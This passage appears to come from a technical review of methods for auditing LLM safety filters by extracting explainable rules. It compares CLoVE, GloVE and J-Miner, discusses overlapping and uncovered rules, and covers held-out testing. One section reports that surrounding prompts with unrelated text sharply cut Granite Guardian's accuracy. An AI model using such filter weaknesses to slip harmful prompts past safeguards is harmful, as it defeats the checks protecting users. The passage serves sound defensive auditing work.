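Some effects were much larger. Without the check, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests, and fidelity to Llama Guard fell from 77% to 32% on SafeRLHF. The text reports a decrease on every data set for Granite Guardian, but the published score on HarmBench rose from 93% to 100%.

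The result for Llama Guard on OpenAIMod is more worrying for the method. Removing the check raised fidelity from 56% to 73% but reduced F1 to zero, which means that the rules found none of the prompts the filter blocked. The rule set with higher fidelity was therefore useless for explaining blocks. The swings suggest that changing a few labels can make a whole rule set block or allow nearly everything.

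### Whether the concepts affect the verdict

Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but their algorithm doesn't test this. LIME alters the prompt and queries the filter again, so it provides some evidence about which words affect the filter's decision. The verifier then checks only whether a concept fits those words, and many concepts can fit the same words.

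In the fish example, "cut off" supports "distressing imagery", but it would also support "violence" or "instructions for using a knife". The verifier also accepted "genuine inquiry", though neither "fish" nor "cooking" has much to do with whether a question is genuine. The second model generates these concepts without information about how the filter works, so a concept may describe how that model processes the prompt better than how the filter does.

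An auditor can separate the words from the concept by writing one prompt that keeps the words without the distressing imagery, such as "How do I cut off the tops of some carrots I am cooking?", and another that keeps the imagery in different words, such as "How do I behead some fish I am cooking?" If the filter blocks the carrot prompt and allows the fish prompt, the explanation is wrong, however well it matched the words LIME highlighted. The test needs many prompts because the result from one pair could be chance.

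The words LIME chooses also differ from those a reader might pick. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared the words LIME chose for several small filters with words that GPT-4o-mini had marked as making a prompt unsafe. F1 between the two sets of words was only 6% to 33%. LIME may still be right, because a filter may rely on words that a sensible reader would ignore. But a language model used as a verifier may reject a concept because LIME's words look irrelevant, even when they influence the filter.

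Islam and Surdeanu tested influence more directly on LEG, a filter they built to mark the words behind its decisions. When they masked the marked words and ran the filter again on one data set, the F1 of its largest version at detecting unsafe prompts fell from 88% to 66% with one word masked and to 38% with three, so the marked words do affect the verdict. Some of the drop is expected, because a prompt reduced to "how to build a" is no longer a dangerous request. Masking random words as well would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the prompt.

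### Rules that stay accurate when the filter fails

Gajcin and colleagues consider it a strength that GloVE's rules are robust, with accuracy that changes little when the prompts are altered. This can be a fault in an explanation, because the rules may not reflect changes in the model's behaviour. On a sample of 100 OpenAIMod prompts, one alteration, which adds unrelated text before and after each prompt, lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points but raised the rules' accuracy by 4.

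The rules must match the filter's decisions less closely once the text is added. In the main results for OpenAIMod, the rules were 1 point less accurate than the filter. With the added text, the filter's accuracy falls by 29 points and the rules' rises by 4, so the rules are 32 points more accurate. A gap in accuracy can't exceed the rate of disagreement, so the rules and the filter must disagree on at least roughly 32% of the altered prompts. Fidelity is then at most about 68%, compared with 83% in the main results.

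The figure is rough because the starting gap and the changes come from different samples. In the results with the FactReasoner comparison, the rules were 7 points more accurate than the filter, which would raise the minimum disagreement to 40%.

Changing the prompts also made the rules match the filter less closely in other tests. Adding text to HarmBench prompts lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 18 points and the rules' by 1, so the two must disagree on at least about 16% of those prompts, compared with 2% before. Inserting punctuation into OpenAIMod prompts raised the filter's accuracy by 19 points and lowered the rules' by 2, which implies that they disagree on at least 22%.

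If pasting unrelated text around a prompt makes a filter much less accurate, the filter has a serious weakness that an audit should report. GloVE's rules don't reveal this weakness, probably because applying them requires a model to judge whether a concept such as "weapon making" is present, and that model is less affected by the unrelated text than the filter is. The model's own errors add to the problem, as with any concept detector.

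Every change in accuracy reported for XSTest is exactly zero, for both filters, their rules and all seven kinds of alteration. A coding error, such as labels in a format that never matched the predictions, seems more likely than coincidence, so these results can't settle whether rules and filters react differently. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, and according to *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM used XSTest's ten categories of such prompts to generate training examples for that filter. The test is therefore also fairly similar to some of Granite Guardian's training data.

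### Whether people could use the rules

Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from within their organisation and showed some of them GloVE's rules and the others GELPE's. Each participant then predicted a guard model's verdict on 10 prompts from XSTest. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%. The difference was not significant, and would amount to about two answers out of 90 if the groups were equal in size.

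The participants rated GloVE's rules higher on every measure of satisfaction, though the paper reports statistical significance only for usefulness (p = 0.04). They found the concepts more useful than words but did not become noticeably better at predicting the filter. The study had no group without rules, so it could not show whether either set helped. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

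### Reading words from inside the filter

In *J-Miner* (August 2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues extract rules whose conditions come from the activations of the classifier being explained. They tested the method on language models they had fine-tuned to give one of a fixed set of labels. They did not test it on a guard model, but one task was recognising toxic comments, which is close to what many filters do.

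The main difficulty is that activations are unlabelled numbers. J-Miner translates them into words with a technique called the Jacobian lens. A language model already has a matrix U that turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For an earlier layer ℓ, the lens estimates a second matrix, J, which describes how activations there affect the final layer on average. Gao and colleagues estimated it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The word scores for an activation vector h at layer ℓ are then

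r = U · Norm(J h)

where Norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before U. The extraction has five steps:

1. Apply the lens at every token of the input in roughly the second half of the layers, and keep the three highest-scoring words each time.
2. Pool these words for the whole input. Each word becomes a variable that is on if the word appeared anywhere in the pool and off if it didn't.
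3. Remove words that name the task or its labels, such as "toxic", and words that appear for fewer than 3% of inputs.
4. Rank the rest by how much more often they are on for one decision than for the other, and keep the top 16.
5. Fit a rule to the classifier's decisions, using only these variables.

Suppose the variable "hate" is on for 60% of the comments that the classifier labels toxic and 10% of the others, a gap of 50 points. Gao and colleagues prove that, when both decisions count equally, the best rule using one such variable has a fidelity of one half plus half the gap, which is 75% here.

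They fitted two kinds of rule. A logical rule combines up to five variables with "and", "or" and "not". A scorecard gives each of the 16 variables a weight, adds the weights of those that are on to a constant, and predicts "toxic" if the total is above zero. The logical rule is closer to an ordinary if-then statement, while the scorecard can represent evidence that accumulates.

### What the words in these rules mean

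A word in a J-Miner rule names an internal event, and the word itself is usually absent from the input. For toxicity, when a word's variable was on, the comment contained that word only 1.5% of the time. In one comment, the words "dark" and "shameless" turned on the variable "hate".

The variables' names can mislead. In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was on because "amazing" was among the lens's top words for "soooo", so the variable may respond to emphasis as much as to praise. "Bad" and "worse" were also on and outweighed it, so the scorecard correctly predicted that the classifier would call the tweet negative. In a logical rule, "not amazing" would mean only that "amazing" was not among the lens's top words, not that the text is dull.

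An auditor should look at the inputs that turn a variable on before describing a rule in plain language. The description "If the classifier detects hate, block" could be misleading, because the variable might also be on for gloomy film reviews.

### Results on held-out inputs

Gao and colleagues chose the variables and fitted the rules on one set of inputs, then tested them unchanged on 3,300 others. Of these, 300 were for text-message spam and 600 were for each of five other tasks. They also fitted scorecards to 16 words taken directly from the text. The table shows fidelity to a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters.

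| Task | Most common decision | Scorecard, words in the text | Logical rule, internal words | Scorecard, internal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

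On toxicity, a logical rule with at most five internal words scored 89.5%, and two internal words gave 86.0%. A constant answer would have scored 57.2%, and 16 words from the text barely improved on that. With five other models of up to about four billion parameters, the scorecard's fidelity on toxicity was between 85.0% and 92.0%. On sarcasm, the logical rule was only three points better than a scorecard of ordinary words.

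Gao and colleagues balanced the test sets, so about half the comments were toxic. If a filter blocked only 1% of its traffic and the rules disagreed with it at the same 9.5% rate on both blocked and allowed inputs, the filter would block only about 9% of the inputs the rules flagged.

The rules are also less faithful to the classifier when it makes mistakes, which are the cases auditors most need to understand. The toxicity classifier disagreed with the human labels on 87 of the 600 test comments, and the scorecard reproduced 71% of those mistakes. It matched the classifier on about 94% of the other 513 comments. Across all six tasks, the scorecard reproduced 66% of 281 mistakes.

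Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the human labels instead of the classifier's decisions. This version reproduced 64% of the mistakes, almost as many as the first version. The scorecard's weights therefore seem to capture mostly how to do the task, rather than this particular classifier's errors. The variables may still reflect some of the classifier's peculiarities, since Gao and colleagues used its decisions to select them.

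### Testing the rules by deleting words

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the text behind a rule affects the classifier. For each input, they deleted the words where the lens had read the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total, then checked whether the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words.

In the comment where "dark" and "shameless" had activated "hate", deleting these two words lowered the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and changed its label from toxic to not toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" did not change the label. Across the toxicity test set, the score moved as predicted in 59% of cases, compared with 38% for random deletions. Across the six tasks, the average advantage over random deletions was 12 percentage points.

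This is better evidence than a verifier's opinion that a concept fits some words, but only 219 of the 600 toxicity comments qualified for the test, mostly because the others lacked an active variable or a suitable set of words to delete. The prediction failed in about two fifths of the 219. A deletion can also switch off several variables at once, as it did in the example, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "hate". And the test counts how often the score moves, while someone auditing blocks needs to know how often the decision changes.

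### When the rules run without the filter

J-Miner can also produce rules that work from text alone. Gao and colleagues trained a small language model (33 million parameters) to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be on, then applied the unchanged scorecard to its predictions. Average fidelity over the six tasks rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the small model often got the variables wrong.

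In a second version, they also trained the small model to predict the classifier's verdict. Its average fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became less accurate. For sarcasm, fidelity was 75.0% with the real variables and 89.3% with the predicted ones, even though the predicted variables had an F1 of only 0.36. The small model had evidently learned to switch on whichever variables led to the classifier's verdict.

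The version with the higher fidelity is therefore the worse explanation, because it reproduces the filter's decisions using conditions that often don't hold inside the filter. An auditor might use it to guess how the filter would treat a new text, but should use the real activations to explain the filter's decisions.

The choice of lens calls for similar caution, because several different rule sets can match the same classifier's decisions about equally well. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens with a simpler one and with a trained dictionary of internal features. Average fidelity was 89.9% with the Jacobian lens, 90.8% with the simpler lens, and 91.7% with the dictionary. They preferred the Jacobian lens because 63 of its 64 variables were complete English words, compared with 24 from the simpler lens, which also produced word fragments and foreign characters.

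### Which method an auditor can use

J-Miner needs the filter's activations at every token and the matrix that turns them into words, so it can't be used on hosted filters. A filter that isn't built on a language model may also have no vocabulary to read words from. J-Miner doesn't retrain the filter, and the only data it needs are general text to set up the lens and a sample of inputs with the filter's decisions. Gao and colleagues used 2,400 such inputs for the toxicity task.

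CLoVE and GloVE work with a hosted filter, but they need many queries per prompt because LIME tests many altered copies of it. They also need a second language model for the concepts, the verification and the labels. LIME works best when the filter returns scores. If the filter returns only "block" or "allow", most deletions don't change its output and so give LIME less information.

For an auditor with access to the filter's weights, J-Miner is better supported by evidence. Gao and colleagues used held-out inputs, reported the score from always giving the same answer, and checked the rules by changing the text. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Gajcin and colleagues tested actual guard models and asked people to use the rules, but their fidelity figures are too inconsistent to rely on. GloVE's concepts are easier to read than J-Miner's single words but have a weaker connection to what the filter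 does.

An auditor without access to the weights could use CLoVE only to suggest concepts for the rules, and skip GloVE's merging. The auditor would label a fresh sample of prompts with those concepts, then fit a small decision tree to the filter's decisions, using both the concepts and ordinary words as features. If the tree splits on the words more than the concepts, that is a reason to doubt the concepts. The sample should include prompts with unrelated text pasted around them, so that the tree might reveal the weakness that GloVE's rules missed in Granite Guardian.

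## Reading rule sets that overlap and leave cases uncovered

The meaning of an extracted rule depends on how the rule set combines it with the others. Two rules may give opposite conclusions for the same prompt, and some prompts may match no rule. How an auditor handles these cases affects both what the rules predict and how faithful they appear.

### Trees, lists and sets

In a decision tree, every prompt meets exactly one rule, so conflicts can't occur and the tree needs no default decision.

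In an ordered list, such as the ones GELPE produces, the first rule whose conditions the prompt meets makes the decision. For example:

1. If the prompt mentions a weapon and asks for instructions, block.
2. Otherwise, if it has a fictional setting, allow.
3. Otherwise, if it describes violence, block.
4. Otherwise, allow.

In an ordered list, a later rule applies only to prompts that match none of the earlier rules. Suppose 100 prompts describe violence and none of them matches the first rule. Sixty are fictional, so they match the second rule, and the filter allows them all. It blocks 36 of the other 40. The third rule, "if the prompt describes violence, block", then has a precision of 90% within the list, but only 36% if an auditor reports it on its own.

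In an unordered rule set, a prompt may match several rules or none. Extraction often produces unordered sets because many methods, such as subgroup discovery and the box-growing method of Fu and colleagues, search for each rule separately. These searches don't prevent overlap or ensure that the rules cover every prompt.

*Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2022) points out that many rule sets that look unordered have a hidden order. For example, when rules conflict, the software may follow the most accurate one. Suppose a medical rule set predicts flu because a patient has a fever, but ranks the rule "if there is blood in the stool, dysentery" higher. The full explanation for the flu prediction then includes the absence of blood in the stool. Readers of an ordered list can see which rules come first, but the ranking in such a set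 is usually not printed with the rules.

Other methods give each rule a positive or negative weight and add up the weights of all the rules that apply. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) notes that when overlapping rules have weights with opposite signs, no single rule can be read as the model's conclusion.

### Conditions that only serve the tree

An auditor could avoid conflicts and gaps by always extracting a tree, but the tree format adds conditions that aren't needed to describe the filter. Suppose a filter blocks a prompt if it mentions a weapon and asks for instructions, or if it names a private person and asks for their address. Two rules with two conditions each, plus "allow" as the default, describe this filter exactly. The smallest tree that makes the same decisions has seven paths with 21 conditions in total.

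If the tree checks for weapons first, one of its paths is "if the prompt does not mention a weapon, names a private person and asks for their address, block". The filter blocks this request whether or not it mentions a weapon. The weapon condition is in the path only because the tree had already split on it, but a reader might conclude that mentioning a weapon would get the request through.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls a condition globally redundant if deleting it doesn't change the rule set's output because other rules with the same conclusion already cover the inputs it excluded. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the other conditions in its own rule. For example, if the concept "weapon" includes bombs, "mentions a weapon" adds nothing to a rule that already requires the word "bomb".

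Siala and colleagues searched for both kinds with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical constraints. They trained 196 classification trees with the widely used scikit-learn software, and the analysis finished within an hour for 175 of them. All 175 contained globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of the conditions on average. Of 177 trees from a program that searches for optimal trees, 135 contained globally redundant conditions, which made up an average of 10% of the conditions in those 135 trees. An auditor can run the same check on an extracted tree and delete redundant conditions one at a time. The check has to be repeated after each deletion because one condition may be redundant only while another is present.

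Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, also found that tree paths are longer than necessary. On gamma-ray telescope data, a tree built by the C4.5 algorithm had about 270 paths with 12 conditions each on average. Their unordered method needed about 42 rules with fewer than four conditions each, and separated the two classes about as well as the tree did. Both studies learned rules from labelled data rather than from a classifier's decisions.

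### One rule set, several fidelity figures

Suppose an auditor tests an unordered rule set on 1,000 prompts.

| Rules that apply | Prompts | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "block" rules | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Only "allow" rules | 540 | 15 | 525 |
| Both (conflict) | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| None | 270 | 54 | 216 |
| Total | 1,000 | 229 | 771 |

The rules cover 730 prompts and conflict on 40 of them. On the other 690, they agree with the filter 660 times (135 + 525). With "allow" as the default decision, the rule set also agrees with the filter on 216 of the 270 uncovered prompts. Fidelity then depends on how the auditor counts the 40 prompts with conflicting rules.

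| Way of counting | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "Block" wins conflicts | 660 + 25 + 216 = 901 of 1,000 | 90.1% |
| "Allow" wins conflicts | 660 + 15 + 216 = 891 of 1,000 | 89.1% |
| Any agreeing rule counts | 660 + 40 + 216 = 916 of 1,000 | 91.6% |
| "Block" wins, uncovered prompts dropped | 660 + 25 = 685 of 730 | 93.8% |

The last figure is the highest because it leaves out the 270 uncovered prompts, on which the default is right only 80% of the time. The default also matters more here than which rule wins a conflict. If "block" wins conflicts and is also the default, fidelity is 73.9%, lower than the 77.1% that an empty rule set would get by allowing everything.

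Coverage can also be counted in different ways. Kovalerchuk and McCoy (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Categorical and Mixed Data with Lossless Visualization*, distinguish adding up the cases each rule covers from counting each covered case once. If every conflict in the example involves two rules and every other covered prompt matches only one, adding up gives a total of 770, or 77% coverage instead of 73%. An auditor who wants to know what share of prompts the rules describe should count each covered prompt once.

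### When any agreeing rule counts

Barakat and Diederich, whose eclectic method fits rules to support vectors, published the procedure they used to measure fidelity. For each test case, it compares each rule's class with the SVM's and adds one to the count for every match. This is the third way of counting in the table. It makes conflicting rules look more faithful than they are, because when two rules assign opposite classes, one of them always agrees with the classifier.

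Overlapping rules can inflate fidelity if a prompt counts as correct whenever any matching rule agrees with the filter. For example, take a rule set with two rules, "if the prompt contains at least one word, block" and "if the prompt contains at least one word, allow". By this count it has 100% fidelity to every filter, but it gives no indication of what any filter will do.

The printed procedure also doesn't stop after a match, so a case that matches two rules could count twice, and fidelity could exceed 100%. It specifies no class for cases that no rule covers. On the hepatitis data, a single rule reached 96% fidelity, so either that rule covered nearly every patient or Barakat and Diederich used a default decision that they don't mention. The program they ran may have handled these cases sensibly, but readers can't check that from the paper.

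They measured accuracy with a similar procedure, so a patient covered by two opposite rules would count as both a correct and a faithful prediction, whatever the diagnosis. This may explain some of the 8.5-point accuracy advantage that two rules had over the SVM on the heart disease data. Conflicts can't have affected the hepatitis result, because there was only one rule.

### Finding the rules that can conflict

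Siala and colleagues use the term negative overlap for two rules that have different conclusions and can apply to the same input. To find such pairs, they ask the SAT solver whether this formula can be true:

B ∧ Lᵢ ∧ Lⱼ

Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the conditions of the two rules, and ∧ means "and". B is background knowledge about which inputs are possible, such as the fact that no prompt has both fewer than 10 words and more than 50. A similar formula can check whether the default decision ever applies, which happens when a possible input meets none of the rules' conditions.

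Siala and colleagues applied the check to rule sets from two software packages, Orange and Boomer. About half of all pairs of rules with different conclusions overlapped in the Orange rule sets, and 99% did in the Boomer rule sets. They expected the Boomer result because Boomer combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy.

Siala and colleagues' test of Anchors is more relevant to an audit, because Anchors extracts rules from an existing classifier. It explains one decision at a time with a rule that is meant to be sufficient for that decision. They generated these rules for four kinds of classifier on three data sets about income, loans and reoffending. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with different conclusions overlapped. These shares are small, but there are many pairs. For a neural network that predicted income, 597 rules formed 3,212 conflicting pairs, so each rule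 conflicted with about 11 others on average. If an auditor explains several hundred blocked and permitted prompts separately, then presents the explanations together as the filter's policy, that policy may therefore contradict itself.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule vocabulary. If every condition requires the presence of a word, every "block" rule overlaps with every "allow" rule, because a prompt can contain any combination of words. The solver also finds possible inputs that people may never send. An auditor should therefore count conflicts on real prompts and use the solver's list to write further tests. For example, if one rule blocks prompts containing "bomb" and another allows prompts containing "recipe", the auditor could send the filter a request for a bath bomb recipe.

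A rule that cannot conflict with others (one without negative overlap) is easier to use as an explanation, because a reader does not have to check the other rules too. Siala and colleagues prove that if such a rule applies to an input, the features it mentions are enough to guarantee the rule set's decision. The proof covers conditions that fix a feature to one value, such as yes-or-no concepts. The guarantee concerns only the rule set's decision, and the filter may decide differently.

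### Giving overlaps a probability

Yang and van Leeuwen's method, TURS (Truly Unordered Rule Sets), does not rank the rules. Each rule gives a probability instead of a verdict. TURS estimates this probability from all the training inputs the rule covers, including those that other rules also cover. When several rules apply to an input, TURS uses the share of each class among all the training inputs that meet at least one of those rules.

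Suppose all 40 conflicts in the example come from two rules. The filter blocks 82 of the 100 prompts that the first rule covers and 30 of the 200 that the second covers. Both sets include the 40 shared prompts, and the filter blocks 25 of those. Together the rules cover 100 + 200 − 40 = 260 prompts, and the filter blocks 82 + 30 − 25 = 87 of them. TURS would therefore give each of the 40 shared prompts a 33% chance of being blocked, although the filter blocks 63% of them.

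Yang and van Leeuwen chose the larger group because overlaps often contain too few inputs for a reliable estimate. They also prove that overlapping rules with different probabilities worsen the model's fit, so the learning algorithm tends to avoid conflicts like this one. This does not help an auditor whose conflicting rules came from another method. That auditor would do better to report that the filter blocked 25 of the 40 prompts that meet both rules, and to test more such prompts if 40 are too few.

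In the 2022 version, a rule that covers only inputs another rule also covers is treated as an exception, and the narrower rule's probability applies. For example, "mentions a weapon in a fictional setting" could have a 10% chance of a block, while the broader rule "mentions a weapon" has an 80% chance. The 2024 version uses the combined group for all overlaps. Here, that group is the same as the broader rule's, so the exception would no longer affect the prediction. The 2022 treatment seems better suited to filters, since auditors often want to know which exceptions a filter lets through.

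Yang and van Leeuwen call the inputs that no rule covers the "else" region and give it its own probability. In the 1,000-prompt example, the probability of a block in that region would be 20% (54 of 270), which is more informative than a default of "allow". They point out that the else rule is the only one whose meaning depends on all the others, because it applies only when none of them does.

Yang and van Leeuwen tested TURS on 31 data sets in their 2024 study. In 13 of the 19 with two classes, the rarer class made up less than 5% of the examples, much as blocked content is rare for many filters. On eight data sets, the rules TURS learned didn't overlap, and on most of the others, overlapping rules gave similar probabilities. The researchers then replaced the combined estimate with the probability from one applicable rule, picked at random. This changed the ROC-AUC by less than 0.01 on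 every data set. ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks one class above the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Picking at random made a larger difference with CN2, an older unordered method.

An auditor can repeat this test with any extracted rule set. If picking at random among the applicable rules changes many predictions, the rules conflict often enough that quoting one of them to explain a decision would be misleading.

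### When no rule applies

Rules cannot conflict if they all conclude "block" and the default is "allow". However, the only explanation for an allowed prompt is then that no rule applied to it, so readers depend more on the default.

The default can make most of the decisions even when a rule set seems accurate. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of existing rule learners on 12 data sets. On average, rules from IDS covered 35% of test cases and rules from RIPPER covered 31%. On census data about income, IDS was 81% accurate, but its rules covered only 6% of cases and the default decided the other 94%.

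Low coverage is not always a fault. If a filter blocks 10% of prompts, "block" rules that cover exactly those prompts describe it perfectly.

Antony and colleagues also propose an algorithm that maximises coverage. It limits the number of rules, their length and their overlap, and requires each rule to meet a minimum accuracy. It picks the rule that covers the most cases, discards any remaining rule that overlaps with it too much, and repeats. Average coverage was 97%, with about seven rules per data set. If a filter rarely blocks, an auditor would have to apply the algorithm to "block" rules separately, because "allow" rules could otherwise account for nearly all the coverage.

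*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a model that checks the rules for one class, then the rules for the other, and passes any input that no rule covers to a black-box model. If the black box were the filter being audited, agreement on uncovered prompts would be perfect, because the filter would be compared with itself. In the 1,000-prompt example, with "block" rules checked first, fidelity would be 95.5%, although the rules cover only 73% of prompts. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) shows that the share of inputs handled by the rules in such models can vary considerably when only the random seed changes, so an auditor should measure coverage over several runs.

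Rules can also apply to a degree. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents FERL, a model in which a rule applies with a strength between 0 and 1, and the remainder counts as ignorance. FERL predicts the best-supported class and any other class whose support is lower by no more than the amount of ignorance. If that includes all the classes, it abstains.

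Suppose the filter blocks 90% of the prompts a rule describes, and the rule applies to a new prompt with strength 0.8. Support for "block" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, support for "allow" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and ignorance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The gap in support is 0.64, which is larger than the ignorance, so FERL predicts "block". If the strength were 0.3, support would be 0.27 for "block" and 0.03 for "allow", and ignorance would be 0.7. The gap would be 0.24, which is smaller than the ignorance, so FERL would abstain.

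FERL does not always abstain when rules conflict, though. If a second rule, for prompts that the filter blocks only 20% of the time, also applies with strength 0.8, FERL's formula for combining rules gives support of 0.55 for "block" and 0.37 for "allow", and ignorance falls to 0.08. FERL then predicts "block" alone, even though both rules apply strongly and point in opposite directions. An auditor using such a model would still have to count conflicts separately.

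Kovalerchuk and McCoy argue that it is better to leave a case unclassified than to classify it wrongly or with low confidence. This makes sense for an explanation because the filter has already decided what happens to each prompt. The rules can leave some of those decisions unexplained, as long as the auditor states how many.

### What to report

An audit report should give coverage, conflicts and uncovered blocks as separate figures alongside fidelity, and state the default decision and how conflicts are settled. For the 1,000 prompts, the auditor would report that the rules cover 73%, conflict on 4%, and agree with the filter on 96% of the covered prompts without a conflict. The filter blocks 25 of the 40 prompts in conflict and 54 of the 270 that no rule covers. All these figures need confidence bounds.

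A breakdown of the filter's 229 blocks is also useful:

| Rules that apply | Blocks | Share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Only "block" rules | 135 | 59% |
| Both (conflict) | 25 | 11% |
| Only "allow" rules | 15 | 7% |
| None | 54 | 24% |

The rule set gives a clear reason for only 59% of the blocks, although its fidelity is about 90% whichever side wins the conflicts.

An auditor should not describe the uncovered prompts as safe. The filter blocks 20% of them, only slightly less than the 23% it blocks overall, so knowing that no rule applied to a prompt barely helps predict whether the filter will block it. Knowing this helps even less in judging whether the prompt is harmful, because the filter may be wrong about some of the 216 uncovered prompts it allows.

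## Testing the rules on held-out inputs

An auditor who measures fidelity on the prompts that produced the rules overestimates it, because the extraction method chose the rules to fit those prompts. In the 2008 study of business news, the tree disagreed with the SVM on 1.7% of the articles it had learned from and 13.3% of held-out articles.

Chance alone can account for much of the difference. If a rule with a true precision of 80% covers ten of the extraction prompts, the filter's output will match the rule on all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A method that tries 1,000 such rules will find about 107 that look perfect.

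Suppose 50 other candidates are perfect. An auditor who keeps every rule without an exception then has 157 rules, with an average precision of 86% on new prompts. All 157 fit the extraction prompts equally well, so the auditor needs new prompts to tell the 50 good rules from the 107 lucky ones. Testing each rule on ten new prompts would leave about 12 of the 107 without an exception, and testing each on 40 would almost certainly leave none.

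A tree learner makes the same kind of selection at every split, so a larger rule vocabulary increases the risk that it picks a condition that scores well only by chance.

### Three sets of prompts

Held-out prompts no longer give an unbiased estimate of a rule set's fidelity once an auditor has used them to choose that rule set over others. Suppose an auditor extracts 50 rule sets with different vocabularies and size limits, each with a true fidelity of 90%, and compares them on 500 new prompts. Each measured fidelity has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring rule set will score about 93% on average, although it is no better than the others.

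R&D World compares this kind of repeated testing to a tipster who sends random predictions to thousands of people and keeps writing only to those whose predictions came true. The few people left at the end see a perfect record. To avoid the problem, an auditor needs three sets of prompts:

1. Before extracting anything, divide the prompts into an extraction set, a selection set and a final test set.
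2. Extract candidate rules from the first set.
3. Use the second set to prune rules and to choose the vocabulary and the size of the rule set.
4. Write down the finished rules, the default decision, the way of scoring conflicts and the measures to report.
5. Run the rules on the final test set once, and report the result whatever it is.

If an auditor changes the rules after a disappointing final test, the final set becomes a second selection set, and the auditor needs new prompts to test the revised rules.

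### Keeping related prompts together

A random split can put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Many attack collections, for instance, contain hundreds of prompts that differ only in the request inserted into a shared template. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect of such leaks by adding 20% to 100% of a test set to a model's training data. The F1 score rose almost in proportion to the share added.

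Two data sets with different names can also overlap. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from another benchmark, HaluEval.

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks for overlap between held-out and training prompts in two ways. The first counts the held-out prompts that share a run of 13 words with any training prompt. The second compares embeddings to find each held-out prompt's nearest neighbour in the training data, which also catches reworded versions of a template. *StepGuard* (2026) applied the second check to a guard model's training data and found that at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest neighbour. The descriptions of software tools did overlap with the benchmarks, so the researchers also trained a model on filtered data, and it was not systematically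 worse. An auditor who finds overlap can likewise remove the related prompts and extract the rules again.

The safest method is to put all prompts from one template, or all rewordings of one request, in just one of the three sets. *The Model's Tell* (2026) goes further and uses separate test sets for new content in familiar attack templates, familiar content in new templates, and new content in new templates. If extracted rules do well on the first set but badly on the second, they probably describe the templates.

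### Other sources, later traffic, languages and paraphrases

Even a careful split of one collection tests the rules only on prompts from that collection, which can overstate how well they work on others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect for linear probes trained to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of four language models, using 18 data sets. The ROC-AUC was above 0.99 on held-out prompts from the data sets used in training, but only 0.83 to 0.92 on data sets left out of training. Accuracy on one data set fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when it was left out, but on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

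This may be partly because the data sets are easy to tell apart. A classifier could identify a prompt's source from the activations with 96.6% accuracy, and eleven of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the source revealed the label. Fomin tested probes against correct labels, but extracted rules have the same weakness. The rule "if the prompt looks like an office e-mail, allow" might match a filter perfectly because every e-mail in the sample came from one harmless archive.

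It is also useful to test the rules on later traffic, since both the prompts and the filter can change. If fidelity is lower on later traffic but the filter still makes the same decisions on the original prompts, people have probably started asking for different things.

Rules extracted from English prompts may not hold in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tested eight guard models on dialogues in English and ten African languages. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 fell from 95% in English to 52% when both the dialogue and the policy were in an African language. The smaller model's fell from 97% to 78%, while PolyGuard's rose from 58% to 61%. A rule such as "if the answer gives dangerous medical advice, block" gives the same result in every language, so it can't match a filter whose decisions change with translation.

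A threshold chosen in English can also fail in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible decision. They set each model's threshold so that the answers it accepted were 95% accurate in English. At the same thresholds, accuracy was 90.0% in Tamil. On human-translated toxicity examples, average accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English and 20 points lower in Thai.

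How an auditor translates the test prompts also affects the results. Du and colleagues compared human translations of the same items with translations by a language model, and the tested models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. An auditor who has a language model translate the English prompts may therefore miss much of the change in the filter's behaviour, so prompts that people wrote in the target language are a better test.

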